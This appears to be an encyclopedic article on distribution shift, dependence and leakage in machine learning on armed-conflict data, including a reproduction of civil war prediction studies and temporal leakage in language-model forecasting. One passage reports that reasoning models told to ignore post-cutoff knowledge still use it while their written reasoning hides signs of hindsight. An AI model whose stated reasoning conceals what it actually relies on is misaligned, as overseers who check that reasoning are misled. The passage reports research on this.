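# Distribution shift and the IID assumption in machine learning on conflict data

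## What the IID assumption promises, and what conflict data look like

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of a machine learning model's training data and that of the cases people later use the model on. The standard theory of how well a trained model will do on new cases rules out this difference by assuming that observations are independent and identically distributed (IID). Under this assumption, each observation is drawn from the same distribution and is unaffected by the others, so past and future cases are interchangeable.

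Researchers use machine learning to forecast how many people will die in fighting in a country or district next month, turn news reports into databases of violent events, map damaged buildings from satellite images, estimate where landmines remain, and recognise military vehicles in radar images. The IID assumption fails to some degree in all of these tasks. Violence clusters, so a battle in one district raises the odds of another next door, and wars differ from one another. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, a study of forecasting deaths in small grid cells, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) add that geopolitical shifts can change the underlying patterns of risk, and that the news reports behind most conflict data miss some of the violence, though how much is hard to establish. The harm this does and the possible remedies depend on which part of the assumption fails.

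### Risk, test error and Hoeffding's bound

Write x for what a model receives as input (last year's deaths in a district, say, or a square of satellite image) and y for the outcome to predict. A distribution P gives the probabilities of all combinations of x and y. A classifier f turns x into a prediction, and a loss function puts a price on mistakes; the simplest charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The true risk of f is its average loss over P:

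R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(x), y)]

With the simple loss this is just the probability of an error on a new case from P. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has the whole of P. What people have is a sample of n cases and the average loss over that sample, the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the f with the smallest empirical risk on the pooled training data. A separate test set is then used to measure how well the resulting f performs on data it was not trained on.

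Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the test result can stray from the truth. Take a classifier that its makers fixed before looking at the test set, a loss between 0 and 1, and n independent test cases from P. Then for any margin ε:

Pr(|R̂(f) − R_P(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.043 for 1,000 test cases. The measured error lies within about 4.3 percentage points of the true error with 95% probability, and four times as many cases would halve the margin. This guarantee requires no knowledge of P or theory of why wars start, and it holds however good or bad the classifier is.

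Independence makes the margin shrink as cases accumulate. Suppose the 1,000 test rows come from 20 districts with 50 rows each, and the rows within a district are copies of one another. Every row still comes from P, so the measured error is right on average over repeated samples. But the test set holds only 20 independent draws, so the same formula now gives a margin of about 30 points. Real neighbouring districts and successive months resemble each other less than copies do, so the correct margin usually falls somewhere in between, and we can't tell where from the row count alone. Dependence also causes problems when related rows appear in both the training and test data, which is why some researchers use blocked cross-validation, testing on whole places or periods held out together.

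When identical distribution fails, the model is used on cases from a distribution Q that differs from P. The test average still converges to R_P(f), but the user needs R_Q(f). More test data from P will not help, since even ten million cases would only give a very precise estimate of R_P(f). For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap between the two risks cannot exceed the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any single event. This bound is mostly useless in practice because computing it would take labelled cases from Q, which the user lacks.

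### Three ways for a distribution to change

Any joint distribution splits into two factors in two equivalent ways, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The main kinds of shift each replace one factor and keep its partner. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives them in this form:

| Kind of shift | Training distribution | Distribution in use |
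|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) P(y \| x) | Q(x) P(y \| x) |
| Label shift | P(y) P(x \| y) | Q(y) P(x \| y) |
| Concept shift | P(x) P(y \| x) | P(x) Q(y \| x) |

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. A plausible example is a damage classifier trained on dense city blocks and then applied to villages. Kinds of image that were rare in training become common, but a patch that indicated rubble before still does. The error rate can rise anyway, because the model was trained on few examples of the images that are now common.

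Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, while what each outcome typically looks like stays the same. For example, when a front line moves away from a region, a smaller share of the newly photographed buildings is in ruins, but ruined buildings look the same as before.

Concept shift changes the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues (2023), whose *RELand* system estimates landmine risk in Colombia, explain that armed groups there laid mines to protect coca crops, drug laboratories and trafficking routes. Distance to a coca field therefore helps predict where mines are. In a war where two armies mined a static front, the same distance would imply quite a different probability of mines, but a model that had learned the Colombian rule would apply it with the same confidence.

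The names hide one complication. Label shift holds P(x | y) fixed, but it does change P(y | x), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the outcome for a given x become the old odds multiplied by a constant:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

where the base rate is the share of cases in which the outcome occurs. The constant is the same for every x. So after a pure label shift a model's probabilities are all too high or all too low, while the order in which it ranks cases survives, and anyone who knows the new base rate can correct the probabilities with one multiplication. No such shortcut exists for concept shift, where the correction may differ from one x to the next.

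Real changes rarely fit just one type of shift in the table. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) observes that covariate shift and label shift are popular because they are intuitive and easy to compute, but that critics have found each insufficient on its own for common problems. He studies a combination in which one follows the other. An offensive that reaches a new province seems to fit this combination better than either shift alone, because it changes both the kind of place under attack and the amount of destruction.

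### Base rates, precision and AUROC

Label shift does its worst when the outcome is rare. Take a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.8, meaning that it flags 80% of the places where violence will occur, and a specificity of 0.9, meaning that it leaves 90% of the peaceful places unflagged. Each rate describes one outcome class by itself, so a pure label shift leaves both unchanged. Precision, the share of flags that turn out to be right, mixes the classes and depends on the base rate. For 10,000 places the arithmetic runs as follows:

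| Base rate | Violent places | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 67% | 88% | 0.85 |
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 980 | 14% | 90% | 0.85 |
| 0.4% | 40 | 32 | 996 | 3% | 90% | 0.85 |

The classifier is the same in every row, but the share of its flags that are right falls from two in three at a base rate of 20% to about one in seven at 2%. Accuracy, the share of all places classified correctly, rises slightly because the classifier does best on peaceful places, which make up a larger share of the total when the base rate is lower. A rule that never flags anything would have 98% accuracy in the second row.

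The last column shows AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Most classifiers produce a score, and the user picks a cut-off above which a score counts as a flag. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the table, the only scores are "flag" and "no flag". The probability that a random violent place gets a flag and a random peaceful one doesn't is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The probability of a tie is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and adding half of that gives an AUROC of 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. Because the calculation always compares one positive with one negative, it doesn't depend on how common positives are. AUROC is therefore a sound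 measure of ranking but a poor guide to how many of the towns flagged for an aid agency will stay quiet.

The fall in precision is familiar to people who map war damage. In *Monitoring War Destruction from Space*, Mueller, Hersh and colleagues (2020) give the example of a classifier that detects 90% of destroyed sites and wrongly flags 15% of intact ones. On a test sample with equal numbers of destroyed and intact sites, its precision is 86%. When only 100 of 100,000 sites are destroyed, it produces 90 correct detections and 14,985 false ones, and its precision falls to 0.6%. They reasonably criticize earlier damage-detection studies for reporting results on artificially balanced samples.

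A classifier's precision depends on the base rate, so a cut-off chosen to limit false alarms in test data may not limit them as well where damage is rarer. Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine*, trained their model on balanced data and saw that a cut-off of 0.5 would produce a considerable number of false alarms. They raised it to 0.655 to reach 90% precision on held-out locations, which reduced sensitivity from 84.6% to 46.5%. The rates they report imply that roughly 35% of those test cases showed damage, whereas they estimate that 2.7% of buildings were damaged nationwide. If the same sensitivity and the same specificity of 97.3% held at that base rate, precision would be about 32%; in the district of Bakhmutska, where they estimate that 42.6% of buildings were damaged, it would be about 93%. The test used points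 and the national map uses building footprints, so these calculations illustrate the effect of the base rate but don't measure the map's actual precision.

The same gap between measures appears in forecasting. *Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) predicts onsets, the start of armed conflict in countries free of it, up to twelve months ahead. Its best model has an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93 for all onsets and 0.84 to 0.86 for "hard onsets", those that follow more than five years of peace. The area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity, falls much further, from 0.71 to 0.15. Some of that drop is a real loss of ranking ability, as the lower AUROC shows, and the rest comes from the rarity of hard onsets, which does not affect AUROC.

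How to interpret a flag depends on which shift has occurred, but unlabelled data may not reveal which. In the table's example, with the flag as the only input, the classifier flags 24% of places at the training base rate of 20%. Suppose it flags 11.4% in a new region where outcomes are not yet known. Under label shift, the base rate must have fallen to 2%, and a flagged place now has a 14% chance of violence. Under covariate shift, the chance is still 67% for a flagged place and about 5% for an unflagged one, which puts the region's base rate at about 12%. Both explanations fit the observed flags exactly. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general point that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two shifts. Analysts have to choose between them using knowledge of the war.

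### Events, cells, images and minefields

Most forecasting begins with a record of events. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, maintains one of the two records that appear most often here. *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines an event as an incident in which an organised actor uses armed force against another organised actor or against civilians and causes at least one direct death at a specific place and date. The record runs from 1989 to the end of 2025 and gives low, best and high estimates of deaths for every event. It covers fighting that involves a state, fighting between non-state groups, and one-sided attacks on civilians.

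Once a pair of opponents has passed 25 deaths in some calendar year, UCDP records all the events between them, including those in quieter years. The Ugandan government and the rebel group UNRF II passed that threshold only in 1997, which is why their 1996 clashes are in the data. Whether a small clash appears can thus depend on what the same opponents did later. UCDP also releases candidate events each month under the same definition. An event that starts in January and ends in February can appear in both months' releases, which is a small but literal violation of independence.

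ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) also uses the event as its unit, but it covers a wider range of events than UCDP. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a battle, and it includes protests, riots and non-violent developments such as peace talks, in six event types and 25 sub-types. Its coders publish weekly from sources in more than 75 languages. They merge simultaneous actions, so an airstrike during a ground battle counts as one battle, and they enter zero deaths where reports give no figure. Event counts from ACLED and UCDP are therefore different outcomes, even before accounting for changes over time in how either organisation records events.

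Both databases list events. A forecasting model also needs cases without events, so researchers divide the world into units of place and time and enter a zero for each unit in which no event occurred. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) use two such units in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, a forecasting competition. A country-month is one country in one calendar month. A PRIO-GRID-month is one cell of a standard grid in one month, with each cell measuring half a degree on each side, or about 55 km at the equator. Competitors predicted the number of deaths in fighting that involves a state. This number is zero in 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months. Mittermaier and colleagues, who entered the competition with 13,110 cells in Africa and the Middle East, report that fewer than 0.4% of cells were non-zero in the average month of their training data.

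How rare conflict appears depends largely on the unit of observation. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports that 77 countries, or 40%, had at least one conflict death in the twelve months from August 2024, compared with the 13% of country-months that are not zero. The two figures cover different years, and the later period was violent, but a longer window would raise the share in any period. The choice of unit therefore determines the base rate and, with it, the precision a given classifier can reach.

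The number of rows is also a poor guide to the number of wars. Mittermaier and colleagues tuned their models on 4,378,740 cell-months, of which at most about 17,500 recorded any deaths. Those cell-months came from a limited set of conflicts, many of which lasted for years. Uppsala University reported 65 conflicts involving states worldwide in 2025, the most since its statistics begin in 1946, and 13 of them were wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A claim that a model works in "new conflicts" rests on a sample of roughly that size, however many cells the conflicts cover.

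News text is used for event coding and for forecasting. In event coding, each observation is an article or a sentence, and the outcome is the type of event it reports. How rare a given type is depends heavily on the search that collected the articles. In forecasting, text supplies the inputs. Mueller, Rauh and colleagues reduce more than six million documents to the shares of 15 topics in each country's news each month. One of their outcomes is any violence, meaning at least one battle-related death in the next three or twelve months. Another is armed conflict, defined as at least 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month. For both, they drop countries where that kind of violence is already under way, and the remaining base rate for hard onsets is only a few per cent.

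The analyst also decides what counts as a case in satellite images. In the Aleppo study, Mueller, Hersh and colleagues cut each image of the city into more than 95,000 patches of 64 by 64 pixels and compared every patch with an image from before the fighting. The outcome is whether the patch contains a building that UNOSAT, the United Nations satellite centre, marked as destroyed. In September 2016, after three years of heavy bombardment, 2.8% of patches did. Dietrich and colleagues use radar images on a 10-metre grid and then combine pixels into buildings.

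Demining records have an unusual advantage because someone has checked the ground. Dulce Rubio and colleagues divide 15 municipalities in the Colombian department of Antioquia, all since declared free of mines, into cells of 500 by 500 metres. A cell is positive if it touches a confirmed hazardous area or a cleared area where deminers found mines, and 1.6% of cells are positive. Earlier studies had often assumed that places with no recorded accident or discovery had no mines, though it was equally possible that nobody had found them yet. Dulce Rubio and colleagues add that some of those studies reported performance only on the training data, under IID assumptions that are difficult to meet. In practice, deminers go to areas that were previously too dangerous to survey, which are likely to differ from the areas that supplied the labels.

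Battlefield sensor data look very different from other conflict data. The best-known public collection is MSTAR, which two American military research bodies released in the late 1990s. Each observation is a radar image of a single vehicle, and the outcome is the vehicle's type. In the standard test, which *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes, a model trains on 3,671 radar images taken at a depression angle of 17° and is tested on 3,203 images of the same ten classes taken at 15°. Targets are far more common in the collection than they would be in any real stretch of countryside. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) counts more than 8,000 images of targets and 100 of empty background.

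Accuracy on the standard test has been near 99% for several years, according to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026). The training and test images differ by two degrees in viewing angle and share the same backgrounds, so their distributions are about as close to identical as field measurements allow, and the figure is credible for those conditions. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a larger benchmark, argues that such ideal conditions cannot show that the recognition problem is solved.

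### Generalisation and adaptation

An environment, or domain, is a group of data from one source, such as a country, a war, a period or a sensor. Methods for handling distribution shift differ in what data they need from the environment where the model will be used. Domain generalisation means training a model on several environments so that it works in a new one without any data from it. Domain adaptation means adjusting a model with some data from the new environment, with or without labels. Dulce Rubio and colleagues design for domain generalisation, since their model has to rank land before deminers have surveyed it. Dietrich and colleagues have domain adaptation in mind when they expect their Ukrainian damage model to work in other regions if there is enough local data to fine-tune it, or train it further.

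Unlabelled data from a new war are often easy to get, because satellites pass overhead whatever happens on the ground. These data can be used to estimate Q(x) but not Q(y | x), so they alone cannot reveal a concept shift, or even distinguish label shift from covariate shift in cases like the one above. Labels would make both possible, but they come slowly. For Aleppo, the researchers had 22 wartime images, but UNOSAT had annotated the city on only four dates in four years.

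## Dependence between observations, and test scores that come out too high

The Aleppo data have about 380,000 labelled rows, from more than 95,000 patches annotated on four dates. But they all come from one city in one war, and a building in ruins on the first date is usually still in ruins on the last. Other conflict data show similar persistence over time. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, which uses two decades of local data from Colombia and Indonesia, reports that models reliably find persistent hot spots a year ahead but are poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalations. Violence also spreads, because armed groups move and retreat across the borders of districts and grid cells.

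The inputs repeat as well. GDP is usually one figure per country per year, so every cell in a country has the same value for twelve months, and a cell's share of rough terrain doesn't change. Rows for neighbouring cells in successive months can therefore be nearly identical in both x and y. This makes a test score less certain than it would be with the same number of independent rows, and can also make it too high.

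### Effective sample size

Suppose someone tests a model on n cells that lie in municipalities of m cells each. Let σ² be the variance of the loss on a single cell, and ρ the correlation between the losses on two cells of the same municipality. Assume for now that losses in different municipalities are uncorrelated. The total loss of one municipality then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², where the first term comes from the cells themselves and the second from the pairs of cells. Averaging over all n/m municipalities gives the variance of the test error:

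Var(R̂) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Independent cells would give σ²/n. The correlated cells therefore measure the error only as precisely as a smaller number of independent ones, the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For example, a test set might have 5,000 cells, 50 in each of 100 municipalities, with a correlation of 0.3 between cells in the same municipality. Dividing 5,000 by 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7 shows that these cells carry about as much information as 318 independent ones. If the model is wrong on 10% of the cells, the correct 95% interval for the error rate is about plus or minus 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 if the cells are treated as independent.

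Dividing the map into smaller cells barely increases the effective sample size. With 5,000 cells in each municipality, there would be half a million rows, but at the same correlation the effective sample size would rise only from 318 to 333. Adding a hundred more municipalities of 50 cells each would double the original 318 to 637. Even 318 is probably too high for a real war, because the formula assumes that municipalities are independent, and fighting crosses their borders.

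Rare outcomes make the problem worse. Blair and Sambanis (2020) tested a model of civil war onset on 15,744 rows, only 11 of them onsets, and got an AUROC of 0.85. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan resampled the test set to see how much this figure could vary by chance and got a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95. The model did not outperform the other models by a statistically significant margin. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (2021), an earlier draft of their paper, says that even the 95% interval understates the uncertainty, because the rows are correlated in time and space.

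### How a random split lets the model see the answers

Leakage is information in training or evaluation that would not be available in real use and that makes test scores too high. A random split of dependent rows easily causes it. If a researcher shuffles a table of country-years and puts 80% of the rows into training, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that the training data includes at least one of the years next to a test row, such as Sudan in 1994 or 1996 for Sudan in 1995. With the municipalities above, a test cell would have on average 39 of its 49 neighbours in the training data.

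A flexible model such as a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, can split the data so finely that terrain and GDP identify Sudan almost as well as its name would. It can then predict a given year in Sudan by repeating what happened there in the adjacent years. This produces a good score in the shuffled test but doesn't help with predictions for a country outside the data.

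How much the model gains from adjacent years depends on the outcome. Ongoing war rarely changes from one year to the next, and in one dataset that Kapoor and Narayanan examined, predicting the same outcome as last year was right 97.5% of the time. Onset is harder to predict this way, because the year after a war begins is usually not another onset.

News data can also contain actual duplicates. Murphy, Sharpe and Huang (2024), in *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting*, report that GDELT, a database that extracts events from news automatically, looks for documents with the same title only within about 15 minutes of the first. A newspaper that reprints a story the next day can create a second event, and a random split may put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set.

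### Four tests and the questions they answer

The usual remedy is blocked cross-validation, and the right choice of blocks depends on where and when people will use the model.

| Test | What the evaluator holds out | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Single rows, chosen by lot | How well does the model fill gaps among places and months that are mostly known? |
| Spatially blocked | Whole districts or groups of adjacent cells | How well does it work in an unlabelled district of a country that supplied training data? |
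| Leave-one-country-out | All rows from one country, with each country taking a turn | How well does it work in a country with no labels? |
| Rolling-origin | Everything after a certain date, which then moves forward for the next round | How well would it have forecast the coming months in places it already covers? |

Spatial blocks work only if they are larger than the distance over which cells resemble each other. Some analysts also discard a strip of cells along the blocks' edges. The blocks can follow administrative borders, as in the Colombian landmine study, which tests by municipality.

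Leaving a country out of the training data removes its own history, but the data can still include events in other countries after the forecast date. A model tested on Mali in 2012 may have been trained on data from Niger in 2015, after the fighting in Mali had affected the region. To find out whether a model could have predicted a country's first war, an evaluator has to hold out the country and also end the training data at the forecast date.

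A rolling-origin test can still produce scores that are too high if its inputs include information that was not available on the forecast date. Statistical offices revise economic figures, and conflict databases add events months after they happened, so the test needs the data as they stood on that date. Even then, the score measures accuracy only for the years tested, and the accuracy of one well-known model of political instability declined in later years.

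Blocking can make test scores too low. An agency that forecasts next month's deaths in districts it already monitors will have last month's deaths for those districts. A leave-one-country-out test removes that history, so it scores the model on a harder task than the one it will do. A demining team that has surveyed every second cell wants predictions for the cells in between, and a random split may be close to the right test for that purpose.

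In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) count dependence between training and test rows as leakage unless the scientific claim concerns a distribution with the same dependence. Test rows should be about as far from the training data as the real cases will be. But researchers often make the broader claim that they can predict civil war after an easier test, on rows closely related to the training data.

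### The reproduction of civil war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan chose civil war prediction as a case study because many researchers believed that complex models did far better there than logistic regression, a much older method that gives each input a single weight. They searched a database of academic literature for titles and abstracts containing "civil", "war" and a word for prediction, and added papers cited in a recent review. Limiting the list to papers published between January 2016 and 14 May 2021 left 124. Of these, 15 focused on predicting civil war and tested their models on separate data, and 12 of the 15 shared complete code and data.

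Kapoor and Narayanan read the code of all 12 papers and found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. All four had appeared in leading political science journals, and none of the errors was visible in the text of the papers. They checked the other eight less thoroughly. According to the 2021 draft, they ran the code for only one of the papers where they saw no problem in the text or code, so more than four of the 12 may contain errors.

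The first paper, by Muchlinski, Siroky, He and Kocher (2016), tested a random forest on data from after 2000. More than 95% of the values in this test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 inputs were missing in every row. The team filled the gaps by imputation, which estimates missing values from the values that are present, but they imputed the training and test data together and included the outcome among the variables. The imputation therefore used each test row's true outcome to estimate its missing inputs, and the random forest then predicted war or peace from inputs that partly encoded the answer.

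Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate this with the share of agricultural exports in GDP, an important input to the model. In the original training data, the values for war and peace overlapped a great deal. The imputed values for war and peace did not overlap at all, and those for peace fell mostly within a narrow range. A decision tree can isolate a narrow range, whereas the risk predicted by a logistic regression can only rise or fall steadily with an input. The leak therefore helped the random forest more than the models it was compared with.

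The problem also affects Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019). Both took the training data that Muchlinski's team had already imputed, in which 17.4% of the values had been missing, and divided it into new training and test sets. Colaresi and Mahmood split the data by date. Wang, whose paper was a comment on errors in the 2016 study, used k-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the rows, divides them into k parts and tests on each part in turn.

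Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) made a different mistake by using every variable in an existing dataset, other than the outcome, as an input. This made the prediction trivial, because the inputs included other databases' counts of civil wars in progress and the estimated duration of a war, which is blank unless one has started.

The corrected analyses impute training and test data separately, or remove the inputs that reveal the outcome. The table compares the best complex model in each study with the best logistic regression. The figures are AUROC, except in the last row, which gives accuracy.

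| Study | Complex model, reported | Logistic regression, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and co-authors | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and co-authors | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

The published figures in the first row understate how much the random forest gained, since Kapoor and Narayanan got 0.95 against 0.83 when they ran the uncorrected code themselves. In the last row, the reported advantage was already tiny. After the correction, the complex model was slightly less accurate than simply predicting a repeat of last year's outcome, which scored 0.975.

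These results are strong evidence that the four papers had not shown what they claimed, but weaker evidence about what complex models can do. The corrected scores in the first row still come from a test set with 19 onsets and almost no real input values, and Kapoor and Narayanan say they don't endorse testing on such data. The next two studies use the same dataset of country-years. A random forest trained on monthly events in small cells has far richer inputs, and the reproduction doesn't show whether it would beat logistic regression on that kind of data.

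### Faults of data handling and faults of dependence

Joint imputation and inputs that give away the outcome are errors in data handling that would inflate scores even if every row were independent. Kapoor and Narayanan demonstrate this for imputation with simulated data. They drew 1,000 cases of war and 1,000 of peace independently, with a single normally distributed input whose mean was one standard deviation higher for war. No classifier can exceed about 69% accuracy on such data. They then deleted a growing share of the input values, imputed the training and test sets together, and trained a random forest. Its measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values, even though deleting data can only remove information.

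Dependence causes trouble even when the code is clean. Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy has a separate class for it, test sets that do not come from the distribution of scientific interest, with three types:

- Temporal leakage occurs when a model that is supposed to predict the future trains on data from after the test cases.
- Non-independence occurs when related rows appear in both training and test data, such as several images of one patient in a study that claims to work for new patients.
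- Sampling bias occurs when the test cases are not representative of those the claim is about, because they all come from one place, for example, or because someone removed the borderline cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan classify sampling bias as a type of leakage because it also produces overestimates of performance. They acknowledge that earlier work did not do this, and the label is a bit loose, since sampling bias can occur without any information passing from the test set to the model. For conflict data, it is the type of leakage closest to distribution shift.

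Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the two kinds of fault in Wang's study one at a time, so their effects can be roughly separated. AdaBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.94 in the original test. It fell to 0.82 when they filled in missing values separately for the training and test data, and to 0.77 when they also replaced the shuffled test with one that trained on years before 1988 and tested on the rest. The best logistic regression barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.81 and back to 0.80. Most of the inflation in AdaBoost's score therefore came from the imputation, and perhaps 0.05 came from the shuffling.

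Those five points are uncertain. They fit the expectation that a flexible model should gain more from near-copies than a simple one, but the later test set contains only 29 onsets. Some of the loss may also be due to real distribution shift, because that test set starts around the end of the Cold War, when the pattern of civil wars changed. In Kaufman's data, where the outcome is ongoing war, the same switch lowered AdaBoost's accuracy from 0.974 to 0.966, but the accuracy of repeating last year's outcome fell just as much.

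### Replies and revised counts

None of the four teams seems to have published a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, although the preprint thanks Kaufman, Muchlinski and Wang for responding to drafts. Muchlinski's team had answered earlier critics, including Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, whose *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It* (2019) objected that the team's 2016 paper had used a single round of cross-validation both to tune the random forest and to estimate its error. Tuning picks the settings that happen to do best on the held-out rows, so the error estimated on those same rows is too low.

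In their response, *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2018) admitted two errors. Two of their graphs did not match their results, and they had posted the wrong code and data for the test on later years and then lost part of the originals. They stood by their findings and cited Colaresi and Mahmood, as well as Wang's replication, in support. Neither paper was independent support, because both used the 2016 team's imputed data. They mentioned imputation only to explain why the reconstructed results differed slightly from the published ones, and Kapoor and Narayanan found the joint imputation in the revised code too. Murphy and colleagues still list the 2016 paper among the advances in the field.

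Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews of similar errors in other sciences, and their totals have changed. The 2022 preprint lists 20 reviews in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. The 2023 journal version lists 22 reviews but only 294 affected papers, probably because it uses a narrower definition, since the preprint's abstract refers to fields with "errors" and the journal's to fields with "leakage". A running list on their website, updated in May 2024, counts 16 affected papers in a radiology review for which the preprint had counted all 62, but its total is higher, at 648 papers in 30 fields. They regard their survey as a lower bound, so none of these totals measures how common leakage is.

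### Language models and the training cutoff

Researchers now also use large language models to forecast political events, which brings back temporal leakage in a form that is harder to remove. A language model learns from text written up to some date, its training cutoff. If researchers test it on a war that began before the cutoff, it may reproduce an outcome described in its training text. For example, Murphy and colleagues describe the fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020 as widely unanticipated, but a model trained on text up to 2025 could "forecast" it without any skill at forecasting.

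*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines leakage as the difference between the tested model and an otherwise identical one that never saw text written between the supposed forecast date and the model's training cutoff. Such a second model rarely exists. Comparing the tested model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff is only a rough substitute, because the information a model can legitimately use also depends on how far a question is from the cutoff.

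Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared how models performed under this instruction with how they performed on questions whose answers they could not have known. A gap remained, and it was larger for models trained to reason at length, even though their written reasoning showed fewer signs of hindsight. Checking the reasoning for such signs would therefore make the models with the larger gap look more trustworthy.

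Giving the model a search engine restricted to older pages can increase leakage. *TEMPO* (2026) found that date-filtered search often did so in tests on stock rankings and salaries, in one case by retrieving the details of contracts published after the cutoff. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives an example from conflict data. For a forecast dated 27 April 2025, the search returned an ACLED update on Ethiopia from August 2024, but the page linked to a situation update of 30 April 2025. Only the title of the later update leaked, but a headline about a captured town would have revealed more.

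Another approach is to train models only on text from before a chosen date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions families of models with annual cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, which would in principle allow a rolling-origin test over 25 years of wars. But these cutoffs are hard to enforce because later material gets into old collections, and even current commercial models can have an effective cutoff that differs from the stated one.

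The cleanest test uses events after the model's training cutoff. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* includes only models whose cutoff precedes all its questions, though it cautions that later information may still have entered during the final stages of training. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark of general news events, excludes a question from a model's results if the question opened before that model's cutoff. This is stricter than requiring only that the outcome come after the cutoff, and it suits wars because early reports often reveal much of the result. Performance fell after the cutoff, and *WorldReasoner* concludes that unfiltered tests can substantially overstate the forecasting ability of recent models. For instance, many of the questions overlapped with the training period of GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is August 2025.

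None of these post-cutoff tests is specifically about armed conflict, and a test that was would have few cases. The period between a recent model's cutoff and the present is often less than a year, and only a handful of wars start in a year. Even with 11 onsets, the interval around Blair and Sambanis's AUROC ran from 0.66 to 0.95. Evaluators can't build up a larger sample just by waiting, because each new model has a later cutoff, and its training data may cover the wars that were clean tests for the last one. They could keep testing the old models, but by the time they had enough onsets, forecasters would probably be using something else.

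## Why forecasting models lose accuracy over time

Anyone who keeps using a forecasting model after it has been tested assumes that later years will resemble the test years. The best-known case in which they didn't is the model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). Goldstone, Bates and colleagues built it for the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA.

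### Four inputs and a matched sample

The model forecasts the onset of instability two years ahead. Instability covers civil wars, genocides and "adverse regime changes", such as a slide from democracy into authoritarian rule or the collapse of a state. Goldstone and colleagues counted 141 such episodes in about 7,500 country-years from 1955 to 2003, and had usable data from two years earlier for 117 of them.

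Goldstone and colleagues matched each onset of instability with three controls, which were stable countries drawn at random from the same region and year. For an African onset in 1969, for example, the controls were three African countries that had been free of instability from at least 1965 to 1971, and the inputs for all four countries came from 1967. In total, there were 351 controls. Medical researchers often study rare diseases in the same way, by comparing each patient with a few similar healthy people. Goldstone and colleagues also drew two more sets of controls to check that the results didn't depend on the draw.

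They then used conditional logistic regression, which gives each country a score β·x, a weighted sum of its inputs, and chooses the weights β so that the country with the onset tends to score highest in its group. If country 1 has the onset and countries 2 to 4 are its controls, the model gives the actual result this probability:

Pr(country 1) = exp(β·x₁) / [exp(β·x₁) + exp(β·x₂) + exp(β·x₃) + exp(β·x₄)]

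Anything that adds the same amount to all four scores, such as a violent decade, cancels out. But the method fits one β to all groups from 1955 to 2003, so it assumes that the relation between inputs and relative risk stayed constant throughout that period.

After trying a large number of variables, Goldstone and colleagues kept four. Regime type has five categories, with full autocracy as the reference.

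| Input | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 36.9 | 13.5–101 |
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 | 2.5–16 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 | 2.2–18 |
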